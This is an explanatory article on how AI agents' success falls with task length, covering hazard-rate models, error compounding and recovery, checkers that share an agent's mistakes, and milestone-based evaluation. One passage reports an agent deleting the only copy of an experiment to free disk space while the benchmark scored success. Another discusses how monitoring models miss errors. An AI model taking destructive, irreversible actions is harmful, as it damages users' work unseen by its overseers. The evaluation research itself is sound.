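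Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, given no failure so far. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = e^(−λt) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

where λ is the hazard rate and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This is the product pᴺ with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds at half of its one-hour tasks should succeed at a quarter of its two-hour tasks.

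Ord checked the formula against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes. A constant hazard implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR had measured 15, which is within the margin of error. Ord thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any of them can end the attempt, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates declined more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. Ord thought people might be better at correcting mistakes, but noted that the human data mixed people of different ability, which could also produce the slower decline.

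### A hazard that appears to fall

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, to the same kind of data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. When κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls as t increases, and when κ is above 1, it rises. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published that February, gives typical values of about 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis.

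With κ at 0.6, the hazard falls by about 24% each time t doubles. The table shows what the shapes imply for three agents or people with the same 50% horizon of one hour.

| | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Typical agent (κ = 0.6) | People (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 15-minute task | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Success on a 1-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
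| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

A lower κ means better performance on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and worse performance on shorter ones. The last row shows the danger of extending such curves beyond the data, since people can clearly work for longer than 0.04 seconds with 99% reliability.

METR uses a different curve, the log-logistic, which fit the results slightly better than the Weibull in Hamilton's comparison. The Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's, and Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right at that level of reliability. An evaluator would need thousands of runs on short tasks to find out, for the reasons behind the 3/n bound.

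### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

A falling curve can arise even if the risk stays constant within each run. Suppose half the tasks carry a 2% risk of failure at every step and the other half 0.1%, for an average of 1.05% per step.

| Steps | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall | Prediction from the average risk | Risk at the next step, among surviving runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
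| 50 | 36% | 95% | 66% | 59% | 0.63% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% | 52% | 35% | 0.34% |
| 200 | 2% | 82% | 42% | 12% | 0.14% |

Overall, 52% of the 100-step runs succeed, whereas multiplying out the average per-step risk would give 35%. The per-step risk among surviving runs falls from 1.05% at the start to 0.34% after 100 steps because most of the hard tasks have already failed, not because any agent has become more careful. Fitting a Weibull curve through the overall results at 50 and 100 steps would give a κ of about 0.65, close to Ord's figure for agents.

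Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, given the right mixture of difficulties. It could even come from tasks whose hazards all rise. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, varied the difficulty, and obtained a fitted κ of 0.53.

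METR's data are especially open to this explanation because the results at 15 minutes and at four hours come from different tasks, not from different points in the same run. A declining curve therefore does not show that agents improve during a run, and the gap between 0.6 and 0.37 does not show that people are better at recovering from errors.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and found little difference between tasks that take a person two minutes and those that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steeply again. So an agent's hazard per human minute would appear to change with task length even if its risk of failure depended only on difficulty.

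### What a second run adds

Repeated runs of the same tasks can partly distinguish a hazard that changes during a task from a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards. If each task has its own constant hazard, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a task twice as long. In the example above, the chance that two 100-step runs of the same task both succeed is (0.13² + 0.90²)/2, or 42%, the same as the success rate for single runs of 200 steps. If the hazard fell within each task with κ at 0.6, the single run would have to be 3.2 times as long to have the same chance of success as the pair. If the hazard rose, the single run would have to be less than twice as long.

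Zhao applied this test to METR's data, comparing runs from different batches where possible because runs in the same batch might share conditions. For GPT-5, the matching task was about 1.2 times as long in the older of two data releases (95% interval 1.1 to 1.4) and about 1.4 times as long in the newer one. An interval entirely above two would be clear evidence of a falling hazard, but no model had one in any of Zhao's main analyses. For each of the five strongest models in the older release, the interval lay entirely below two, which points towards a rising hazard.

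The second finding is less well supported than the first. In the newer release, only three of the five strong models that Zhao could test across batches had intervals below two. METR used expert estimates for the 29% of its tasks that had no valid human timings. When Zhao left those tasks out, none of the ten strongest models in the newer release had an interval below two. The method also assumes that long and short tasks have the same mixture of difficulties per unit of time, and that repeated runs of a task are independent.

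Even a secure result below two would have more than one explanation. The risk of failure might rise during a run, for instance because errors accumulate. Alternatively, longer tasks might contain work that is harder for agents than the extra human time suggests, which fits the steep rise that Nguyen and Fithian found beyond 30 minutes. Zhao recommends running agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, using the first hour of a four-hour task as the one-hour task.

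## What happens after an agent makes a mistake

Zhao's analysis left open whether an agent's risk of failure rises during a run because errors accumulate. A count of failed runs can't settle this because it doesn't show what happened between the first error and the end of the run.

An agent may repair its error. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes an agent that had to set a spending limit worth 20,000 Chinese yuan. It entered 20,000 dollars, noticed the mistake and changed the limit to 2,857.14. An error may also do no damage, as when an agent writes a wrong line in a file that the task never uses. Other errors may make later ones more likely. An agent that blames the wrong file for a software fault will probably then edit and test that file.

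The formula pᴺ treats every error as fatal, so it underestimates success if agents repair errors or if the errors are harmless. If any error is in fact fatal, later errors can't change the outcome, so p should be the success rate at steps with no earlier errors. When errors lead to more errors, an evaluator who averages over all steps, including those that follow an error, gets a lower p and predicts too few successes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a similar point about long chains of reasoning. Later errors do reduce the chance of success when a run could have survived the first one, because each further error makes recovery harder.

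### Errors placed in a model's history

The most direct way to test whether errors cause further errors is to insert some and observe the results. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of many five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so earlier errors are not counted again.

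All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would have been 86%. These models seem to become less accurate as a run's history gets longer, even when every entry in it is correct. Earlier errors cannot explain the shortfall, because there are none before a run's first error.

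The researchers then replaced the model's own answers with artificial histories that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect when the history was fully correct, but their accuracy fell consistently as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow errors with more errors. Larger models were better at handling long histories, but they were not better at handling errors in those histories.

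Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 when all earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right result rather than a likely continuation. The system also removes earlier reasoning from the history, which may lead the model to treat each turn as a new problem.

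Asking models to check their earlier answers was less effective. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks lengthened the history until it filled the context window. The Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the checks. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked well, but this is safe only if those turns contain everything the agent needs.

Later experiments found similar copying in other settings. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven openly available models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing wrong answers in the conversation. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated a wrong answer they had seen. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small models that had just seen a tool call fail. The failed call was often the model's most likely next action, although it had never been the most likely before the failure.

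In a real task, an error can remain both in the agent's record of what it did and in the files or accounts it changed. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that Sinha and colleagues had no outside environment and so could not separate the two. As its title states, removing an error from the record can make matters worse if the error is still in the environment. For example, if an operator wrongly closes a valve and then removes the entry from the log, the valve stays closed and the next shift doesn't know to check it. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which deleting a failed step made the agent most likely to repeat it, which suggests that a recorded error can be a useful warning as well as a bad example.

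The result for reasoning models is encouraging because many current agents use them. But it covers only errors in the record, and a reasoning model might ignore its earlier wrong answers and still build on a file it has damaged. Sinha and colleagues also read people's notes on failed runs from three more realistic sets of tasks, and judged that 20%, 48% and 33% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough and come only from failed runs, and an agent that repeats itself may be stuck on a hard task rather than influenced by its earlier errors.

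### First mistakes in 2,518 runs

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied what follows a mistake in longer and less artificial runs. They collected 2,518 runs in software repair, computer use through a text terminal, and biological data analysis, and released some of them as the TRAVERSE benchmark. They counted a step as a mistake if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had and that led away from a solution. Two people marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements.

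The agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The paper also gives the number of runs that succeeded despite a mistake and the number that failed without a decisive one. The other two numbers below follow from these:

| | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| No marked mistake | About 800 (32%) | 588 (23%) |
| At least one mistake | 343 (14%) | About 780 (31%) |

An evaluator who used these labels and assumed that a run fails exactly when it contains a mistake would be wrong about 37% of the runs, and would expect 55% to succeed when only 46% did. The misjudged runs are the 343 that succeeded despite a mistake and the 588 that failed without one. According to Rahman and colleagues, the 588 failures built up over several weak decisions. A per-step estimate would miss such failures even if it accounted perfectly for recovery from mistakes.

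The 30.5% also combines very different results for different kinds of work. After a mistake, agents solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the computer-use tasks, which supplied nearly three quarters of all runs. The software agents usually failed to notice the mistake in their own reasoning. Rahman and colleagues think these agents did better because a failing test or an error message revealed the mistake, and a passing test confirmed the repair. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but lacked feedback to help them fix it. The explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and Rahman and colleagues call the recovery results and the comparison between fields directional.

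Mistakes also came in clusters. The table shows how often a step was wrong after a correct step and after a wrong one. Its figures come from *The Deterministic Horizon* and cover errors in keeping track of a problem's state during reasoning.

| Setting | Error rate after a correct step | Error rate after a wrong step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of reasoning | 3.1% | 8.9% | 6 points |
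| Software repair | 3.0% | 40.4% | 37 points |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | 53 points |

THERP's equations express this difference as the degree of dependence, which is close to the "low" level for the chains of reasoning and close to the "high" level for computer use.

Clustering of errors can badly distort a per-step estimate. With the error rates for software repair, about 4.8% of steps in a long run would be wrong. With that average, pᴺ gives a 25% chance that a 28-step run contains no error. With the 3.0% rate that applies while the history is clean, the chance is 43%.

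Errors can cluster even if none causes another, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose no step affects any other, and agents get half the steps wrong in the 8% of runs where the task is too hard for them, but only 1% wrong in the rest. The error rate would then be 3.1% after a correct step and 41% after a wrong one, almost the same as the figures for software repair. Wang and colleagues warn that differences in task difficulty may explain part of such patterns. They cite a more careful comparison of repeated runs of the same tasks by the same models, in which a tool call that departed from the usual path made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. Some of the clustering therefore probably arises within runs, but if hard tasks are part of the cause, the raw ratios overstate how much.

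Two language models also judged whether each mistake was new or followed from an earlier one. According to the main judge, the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Even so, the final step looked correct in about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, so reading only the end would not have revealed the failure.

An agent's mistake can do damage without changing its score. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted a large directory that held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It finished its task, and the benchmark recorded a success. Depending on the judge, between three and 14 successful runs included an irreversible, destructive action. An evaluator who cares about such actions needs to count them separately from task failures.

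### Repaired errors and harmless ones

Rahman and colleagues counted a run as recovered if it solved the task, whether the agent had fixed the mistake or the mistake had turned out not to matter. Li and Cai distinguished these cases by having a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, find every error in runs by a small model, Qwen3-8B, and decide whether the agent later corrected it. They used two benchmarks that test tool use over several exchanges, BFCL-v3 and τ²-Bench (a successor to the customer-service simulation τ-bench). The first five rows below come from their results, and the last three follow from them.

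| | BFCL-v3 | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79.4% | 96.0% |
| Steps with an error | 16.3% | 28.7% |
| Wrong steps later corrected | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Runs with errors in which the agent corrected all of them | 18.0% | 3.4% |
| Tasks completed successfully | 41.8% | 33.6% |
| Tasks failed | 58.2% | 66.4% |
| All runs with no error left uncorrected | 34.9% | 7.2% |
| Runs that succeeded with an error left in place | At least 6.9% | At least 26.4% |

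On both benchmarks, far more runs contained an error than ended in failure. On τ²-Bench, 96% of runs contained an error and 66% failed. Repair explains little of that gap, because the agent corrected all its errors in only about 3% of runs. At least 26% of all runs, which is most of the successful ones, must therefore have succeeded with an uncorrected error. On BFCL-v3, repair may explain more of the gap.

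The judge may have marked merely clumsy steps as errors, which would inflate the share of harmless errors. The calculation also assumes that the judged runs succeeded about as often as the benchmark runs. Even with these caveats, the gap on τ²-Bench is large. With errors at 28.7% of steps, pᴺ would match the observed success rate only if runs lasted about three steps.

The low recovery rate is not fixed either. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors, each pair from a single task, and found that agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors. The figure was 76.0% when the later error was of the same type as the earlier one and 47.5% when it was not. Agents may have reused a fix that had just worked, in which case an early error can make a later one less harmful. But some types of error may be easier to correct, which would raise the figure for same-type pairs even if agents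 learned nothing from the earlier error.

In a test cited by Wang and colleagues, agents flagged 91% of tool faults that produced an explicit error message but only 59% of those that produced a plausible wrong value. Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs, mostly from question answering. In 72% of these runs, something in the record contradicted the agent's mistaken belief before the run failed, but agents acted on the contradiction in only seven runs. They often changed their next action but kept the belief behind it, and no response fully removed the error.

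That last finding is weak evidence of how often agents recover in general, because Wang and colleagues chose only failed runs, which left out any run that an agent rescued completely. The labels also came from a language model. In 59% of the runs where people had marked the decisive mistake, the model placed the start of the error within one step of it, but nobody had yet checked its labels for evidence and recovery against human ones. The study is better evidence of why recovery fails, which is often because the agent does not use information it already has.

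### Three rates instead of one

To show how recovery affects a long run, Wang and colleagues describe a model in which a run is always clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r or fails with probability b. A failed run stays failed. If c is the share of runs that are clean and x the share that are contaminated, then after one more step

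new c = (1 − q)c + rx

new x = qc + (1 − r − b)x

and the remaining runs have failed.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with q = 3% and b = 5%. If r is 10%, then after the first step 97% of runs are clean and 3% are contaminated. After the second, 94.4% are clean, 5.5% are contaminated and 0.15% have failed. The table shows these shares after 100 steps for several values of r.

| Recovery rate per step (r) | Failed | Still contaminated | Clean |
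|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 6% | 5% |
| 5% | 69% | 8% | 23% |
| 10% | 56% | 8% | 36% |
| 20% | 41% | 6% | 53% |

Doubling the recovery rate from 10% to 20% lowers the failure rate from 56% to 41%. The failure rate falls by less than half because the chance that a contaminated run fails before it recovers, b/(b + r), falls only from one third to one fifth. With the same q, pᴺ would give a 95% failure rate because it counts every run that was ever contaminated as a failure.

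Wang and colleagues conclude from the model that long-run survival depends mainly on recovery, and Rahman and colleagues argue that developers should worry less about how often agents err than about catching the first error. But halving q, the rate of new errors, would lower the failure rate from 56% to 36%, a larger drop than doubling r, the recovery rate, would give. This holds for other values too, because halving q roughly halves the number of contaminations, while doubling r never quite halves the chance that one becomes fatal. Working on recovery is therefore the better choice only if recovery is easier to improve.

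Training can change the error rate and the correction rate separately. When Li and Cai trained Qwen3-8B with a standard reinforcement-learning method, it made fewer errors but corrected about the same share of them. Their own method, which has the model practise continuing from points where a run went wrong, reduced errors further and raised the correction rate by 2.5 percentage points over the standard method. The average score on the two benchmarks rose from 39.6% for the untrained model to 41.3% with the standard method and 45.4% with theirs. Because their method improved both rates, we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from better recovery.

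The model can also represent errors that spread, by making contaminated runs more likely to fail. Raising b from 5% to 10% while r stays at 10% increases the failure rate from 56% to 74%. The model represents harmless errors less well, because it has no separate state for errors that never matter. A run that is still contaminated at step 100 may succeed or fail depending on what the error was. The model also cannot represent a run that fails without a prior error, as 23% of the runs collected by Rahman and colleagues did.

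Nobody has measured all three rates for a real agent. An evaluator would need to know when each error began and ended, but most studies record only whether the agent corrected the error or whether the task succeeded. For example, Qwen3-8B eventually corrected 19% of wrong steps, but that figure is not a value of r, because r is a chance per step.

### Fine or badly derailed

In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call the idea that errors compound independently "a useful null model", meaning a baseline to compare results with, not an established law. They conclude that long runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, for reasons researchers cannot yet predict.

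Their clearest example is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order and then fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not coincide with the model running out of room for its history. In these derailed runs, r dropped almost to zero.

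The evidence against independent compounding is that many successful runs contain errors and that errors cluster within runs. A split between good and bad runs is not enough alone, because independent compounding also divides runs into perfect ones and failures. The split is less general than Chen and colleagues suggest, since about 43% of the failed runs in Rahman and colleagues' collection had no identifiable turning point. Vending-Bench dates from early 2025, and better models may derail less often. But its score is an amount of money, so it can show partial success that a pass-or-fail test would hide.

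The null model's prediction, pᴺ, is still worth calculating as a baseline. An agent that succeeds much more often than this is probably recovering from errors or making harmless ones. If it succeeds much less often, it may perform worse as its history gets longer, or the tasks may fail in ways that can't be seen in any single step.

### A checker that makes the same mistake

If agents seldom notice their own errors, a developer can have a second model check the work. How much this helps depends on how often the second model would make the same mistake.

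Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. In a second collection, with 349 models and more answer options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but so did accurate models from different companies. A stronger checker may therefore make fewer errors than a weak one, but those errors may be more like the agent's.

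Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people might choose them too, but the reason for the agreement hardly matters for checking. Suppose a checker answers each question itself and objects if its answer differs from the agent's. If it were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the agent, and picked among three wrong answers at random, it would let about 3% of the agent's errors through. If it is instead wrong on half of the questions the agent gets wrong, and gives the same answer as the agent on 60% of those they both get wrong, it lets 30% through. Kim and colleagues found the same problem when one model graded others. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it shared the mistake.

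More checkers do not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which model to trust. For comparison, if 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

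Voting worked in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle because the errors were mostly random slips in a procedure the model could follow, and another attempt usually gave the right answer. But a model that misunderstands a law will misunderstand it again, and other models trained on similar material may do the same. Whaley and Kelly make a similar distinction between a slip and a misdiagnosis.

A human checker can also share the first operator's assumptions, which THERP's high dependence level allows for. If both use the wrong page of the procedure, the checker will pass every wrongly set valve as correct. A plant can reduce this risk by bringing in someone from another shift or sending the checker to look at the pipes. Giving a second model an empty history is like changing the shift. It removes whatever the first model picked up during the run, but not the misconceptions the two share from training.

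Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. The supervisors were confident but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what might be wrong.

Checking a long run is also harder than answering a question. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models whether complete runs contained a mistake. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the flawed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged contained no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the flawed runs. No model identified the first mistake in more than a third of the flawed software or computer-use runs.

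A checker with different training can do better. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on steps that people had labelled, and used it to choose among several attempts at each task. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on one set of terminal tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software repairs. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which three different monitoring models outperformed three copies of one model by a factor of 2.4 with the same computing budget. Different models evidently share many errors, but not all.

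A checker can also use information that the agent did not. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent model reading the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 74% of their failed runs, though they did not rerun any of them with such a checker. Testing the repaired code by running it is a stronger check because the result does not depend on either model's judgment, unless the agent based the test on the same mistaken assumption as the repair.

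## Estimates that combine steps and whole runs

An evaluator can also work between the two levels by dividing a run into a few stages. Each stage ends at a milestone, an intermediate state that a person or a program can check. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on training agents to operate ordinary desktop software, gives an example with three milestones. The agent updates a record, prepares a report and exports it as a searchable PDF. The chance of completing the whole task is then

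P(success) = P(record) × P(report, given record) × P(PDF, given record and report)

This is the chain rule of probability. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that it is exact no matter how strongly the stages depend on each other. To apply it, each factor must be the success rate among runs that completed every earlier stage, and a run must fail if any stage fails.

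Suppose that out of 1,000 runs, 950 update the record, 855 go on to prepare the report, and 684 go on to export the PDF. The stage rates are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and their product is 0.68. An evaluator who tests the last stage from a clean start, using a report that a person prepared, might find a success rate of 0.90, which would raise the product to 0.77. The gap of nine percentage points comes from problems that the earlier checks did not catch, such as a broken image in the report or a confusing record of the agent's earlier actions.

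Lin and colleagues also show that the error in the product can't exceed the sum of the errors in the stage rates. Here only one rate is wrong, by ten points, so the product is off by at most ten. With twenty stages, an error of one point in each could put the product off by almost twenty.

Damage of this kind appears to be common in runs that fail. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median delay before a fault became visible was 67% of the run's length. A test that started halfway through from a clean state would have missed more than half of these faults. But the sample contains no successful runs, so we can't tell from it how often early faults do lasting harm.

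### Starting a stage where real runs arrive

If an evaluator takes all three stage rates from the same 1,000 complete runs, the product of the rates equals the share of runs that succeeded. Dividing the task then shows where runs fail but doesn't make the estimate of overall success more precise. To gain precision, the evaluator has to test the later stages more often than complete runs reach them, by saving the agent's state at each milestone and restarting from it.

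The NorthCUA developers do this to produce training examples. When an attempt passes a milestone check, their system saves the workspace and the agent's notes on completed work, useful findings and remaining goals. The next attempt starts from both. After the last milestone, a program checks the complete result against all the requirements, including those from earlier stages. An evaluator could use similar snapshots to measure stage rates, but would need a random sample of the states that passed each check, because restarting every time from one unusually tidy workspace would bring back the clean-start problem.

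A snapshot also has to include whatever affects later success. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) notes that a milestone may not be enough when limited resources or time carry over from one stage to the next. An agent that reaches the last stage with five permitted actions left is in a worse position than one with fifty, even if their files are identical.

Some models never get far enough in a task to supply their own starting states for testing the later steps. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) tests coding models before their final training, when their success rate on complete tasks is typically zero. It starts them partway through a successful run by a stronger model and measures whether they can finish. This result cannot be used as a factor in the chain rule, because the weaker model might never reach that state on its own.

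### What division buys when success is rare

If an evaluator runs N trials of each stage, the relative error of the product (its standard error divided by its true value) is approximately

√[(1 − p₁)/(p₁N) + (1 − p₂)/(p₂N) + …]

The table compares 100 trials of each of three stages with 300 complete runs.

| | Each stage succeeds 10% of the time, the whole task 0.1% | Each stage succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task 73% |
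|---|---|---|
| 100 trials per stage | 52% | 5.8% |
| 300 complete runs | 183% | 3.5% |

For the rare outcome, 300 complete runs have a 74% chance of producing no successes. An evaluator would need about 3,700 complete runs to match the precision of the stage trials. For the common outcome, complete runs are more precise. With three equally difficult stages and the same total number of trials, dividing the task improves precision only if the whole task succeeds less than about 7% of the time. Stage trials are shorter, though, so they may still cost less to run.

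Reliability engineers have long used this idea to estimate the chance that a structure or machine will fail. In subset simulation, they work through a series of increasingly severe conditions, each fairly likely given the one before, until they reach failure. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples at each stage can make the result very inaccurate. In the rare case above, with 20 trials per stage, there is a 32% chance that at least one stage has no successes, which would make the estimate zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a related technique to a language model's internal activations and reports fewer estimates of zero than with earlier methods.

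The calculation works equally well for rare failures if the stages lead to failure instead of success. For example, an agent might enter a wrong amount, its checks might miss the error, and the payment might go through. If each event has a 10% chance given the one before, the probability of the harmful outcome is 0.1%.

### The milestone method and its test

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this approach to agent evaluation in 2024, calling it the "milestone method". They wanted to estimate an agent's chance of completing dangerous tasks that it almost always failed, such as acquiring resources or setting up its own infrastructure. They divided each task into ordered milestones, started the agent at each one from a human-written solution, and combined the success rates.

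Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten harmless tasks, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. Each attempt at a later milestone started from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone, rather than from a written solution, and had as many messages left as that run. They graded the complete runs in two ways. Strict grading required the agent to submit the right answer at every milestone in order, while outcome grading counted only the final answer.

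| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Complete runs, strict grading | Complete runs, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program, run it, modify it again | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 2 | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| Time a marathon runner's journey to the Moon | 2 | 18% | 20% | 25% |
| Write three linked scripts about a number sequence | 3 | 67% | 72% | 76% |
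| Work out who failed to give a present | 3 | 32% | 38% | 48% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 5 | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Analyse a file of food sales | 2 | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Use a Fibonacci number in two calculations | 3 | 25% | 27% | 29% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 2 | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Submit 1, then keep doubling it | 8 | 95% | 96% | 96% |

The milestone estimates agreed well with strict grading: only one task, modifying a program, fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval. Under outcome grading, the estimate was too low for all ten tasks, and seven fell outside the interval. The marathon and number sequence tasks missed it by less than two percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 runs. The gaps for the folders and freon tasks are far too large to be chance.

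Højmark and colleagues attribute the underestimate to the fixed sequence of milestones, which covers only some of the ways to succeed. In the folder task, 46 runs got every milestone right in order, but 79 reached the right final answer. The other 33 must have skipped a milestone, taken them out of order or recovered from a wrong answer. Most of the error therefore came from defining success too narrowly, and much less came from multiplying the stage rates.

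Højmark and colleagues also proved that the method reduces variance when each milestone gets as many trials as there are complete runs. But their experiment provides little evidence about accuracy for rare outcomes, because nine of the ten tasks had success rates of at least a quarter. Both models are also long out of date. The lasting result is that multiplying stage rates can work well and still give the wrong answer for the task people care about.

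They found much larger errors in a second method from Phuong and colleagues, meant for tasks where the agent could not pass even the separate milestones. At each step the agent proposes several actions in order of likelihood, and an expert picks the first one that would help. Choosing the action in position i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so every step at least halves the estimate, even if the agent's first proposal would always help. For the doubling task, which the agent completed 96% of the time, the method estimated a success rate of 0.4%, about the same as halving 100% eight times.

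### Products and complete runs in 2026

A larger comparison, *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), found an error in the same direction. It tested 19 models on jobs that involved a series of requests to simulated online services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. Each job was a subtask in a chain of up to 20, and the models attempted both the single subtasks and the chains. For each model and each simulated service, Wan and colleagues multiplied the success rates of the single subtasks. They left out two sets of chains that had long stretches no model could pass.

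For chains of two subtasks, the product was 84.3% and the observed success rate 84.4%. For chains of 20, the product was 41.4%, but the models succeeded 74.4% of the time. Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons for this gap. First, the grading covered only a chain's final result and the earlier subtasks it depended on, so an agent could skip some of the work. Second, a model that handled the early subtasks of a service also tended to handle the later ones.

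The data don't show how much each reason contributed. The grading probably contributed a lot, since a typical successful run of a 20-subtask chain needed only 14 requests or other actions. As in the test by Højmark and colleagues, the product then applies to a harder task than the one the agent had to complete.

Even the close agreement at two subtasks only weakly supports the product, because large errors for individual services cancelled out in the average. The single-subtask rates also didn't capture the final-answer stage. In 77% of the failures on long chains, the agent had made all the required changes but returned a wrong or incomplete final answer. Two of the nine services accounted for nearly all of these cases, so the problem may lie with particular tasks rather than with long chains in general.

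*Imaging-101* (2026), a set of scientific imaging problems for coding agents, reports how often Claude Opus 4.6 solved the complete problem, broken down by whether its plan and its program modules were correct. The result for correct plans with incorrect modules can be calculated from the published totals.

| | Correct modules | Incorrect modules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | 5 of 7 solved | 8 of 22 solved |
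| Incorrect plan | 1 of 6 solved | 3 of 22 solved |

If the agent had solved a problem exactly when it got both parts right, it would have solved seven of the 57 problems. It solved 17, including only five of those seven. This rule therefore wrongly predicted failure on 12 problems and success on two, though these numbers are small.

A product can also be far too high. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tested six language models on 354 mathematics problems divided into milestones. Depending on the model, 33–48% of the problems were never solved as a whole even though the model solved every milestone separately. This happened even when the researchers supplied a list of the milestones and all their answers. Removing apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24–37%. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts and the complete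 problem in none, so the product would have been 100% and the true rate close to zero.

These percentages do not apply to mathematics problems in general, because the researchers chose problems where one model could solve the parts but not the whole. Their standard for a milestone was also lenient, requiring only one correct answer in eight attempts. A model that is right 30% of the time at each of three milestones would usually meet that standard at all three, although the product of its rates is only 2.7%. The researchers also left out the last step, in which the model combines the intermediate results, because testing it would have revealed the answer. An evaluator who multiplies stage rates needs to include a stage for combining the results.

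### What a record of failures can support

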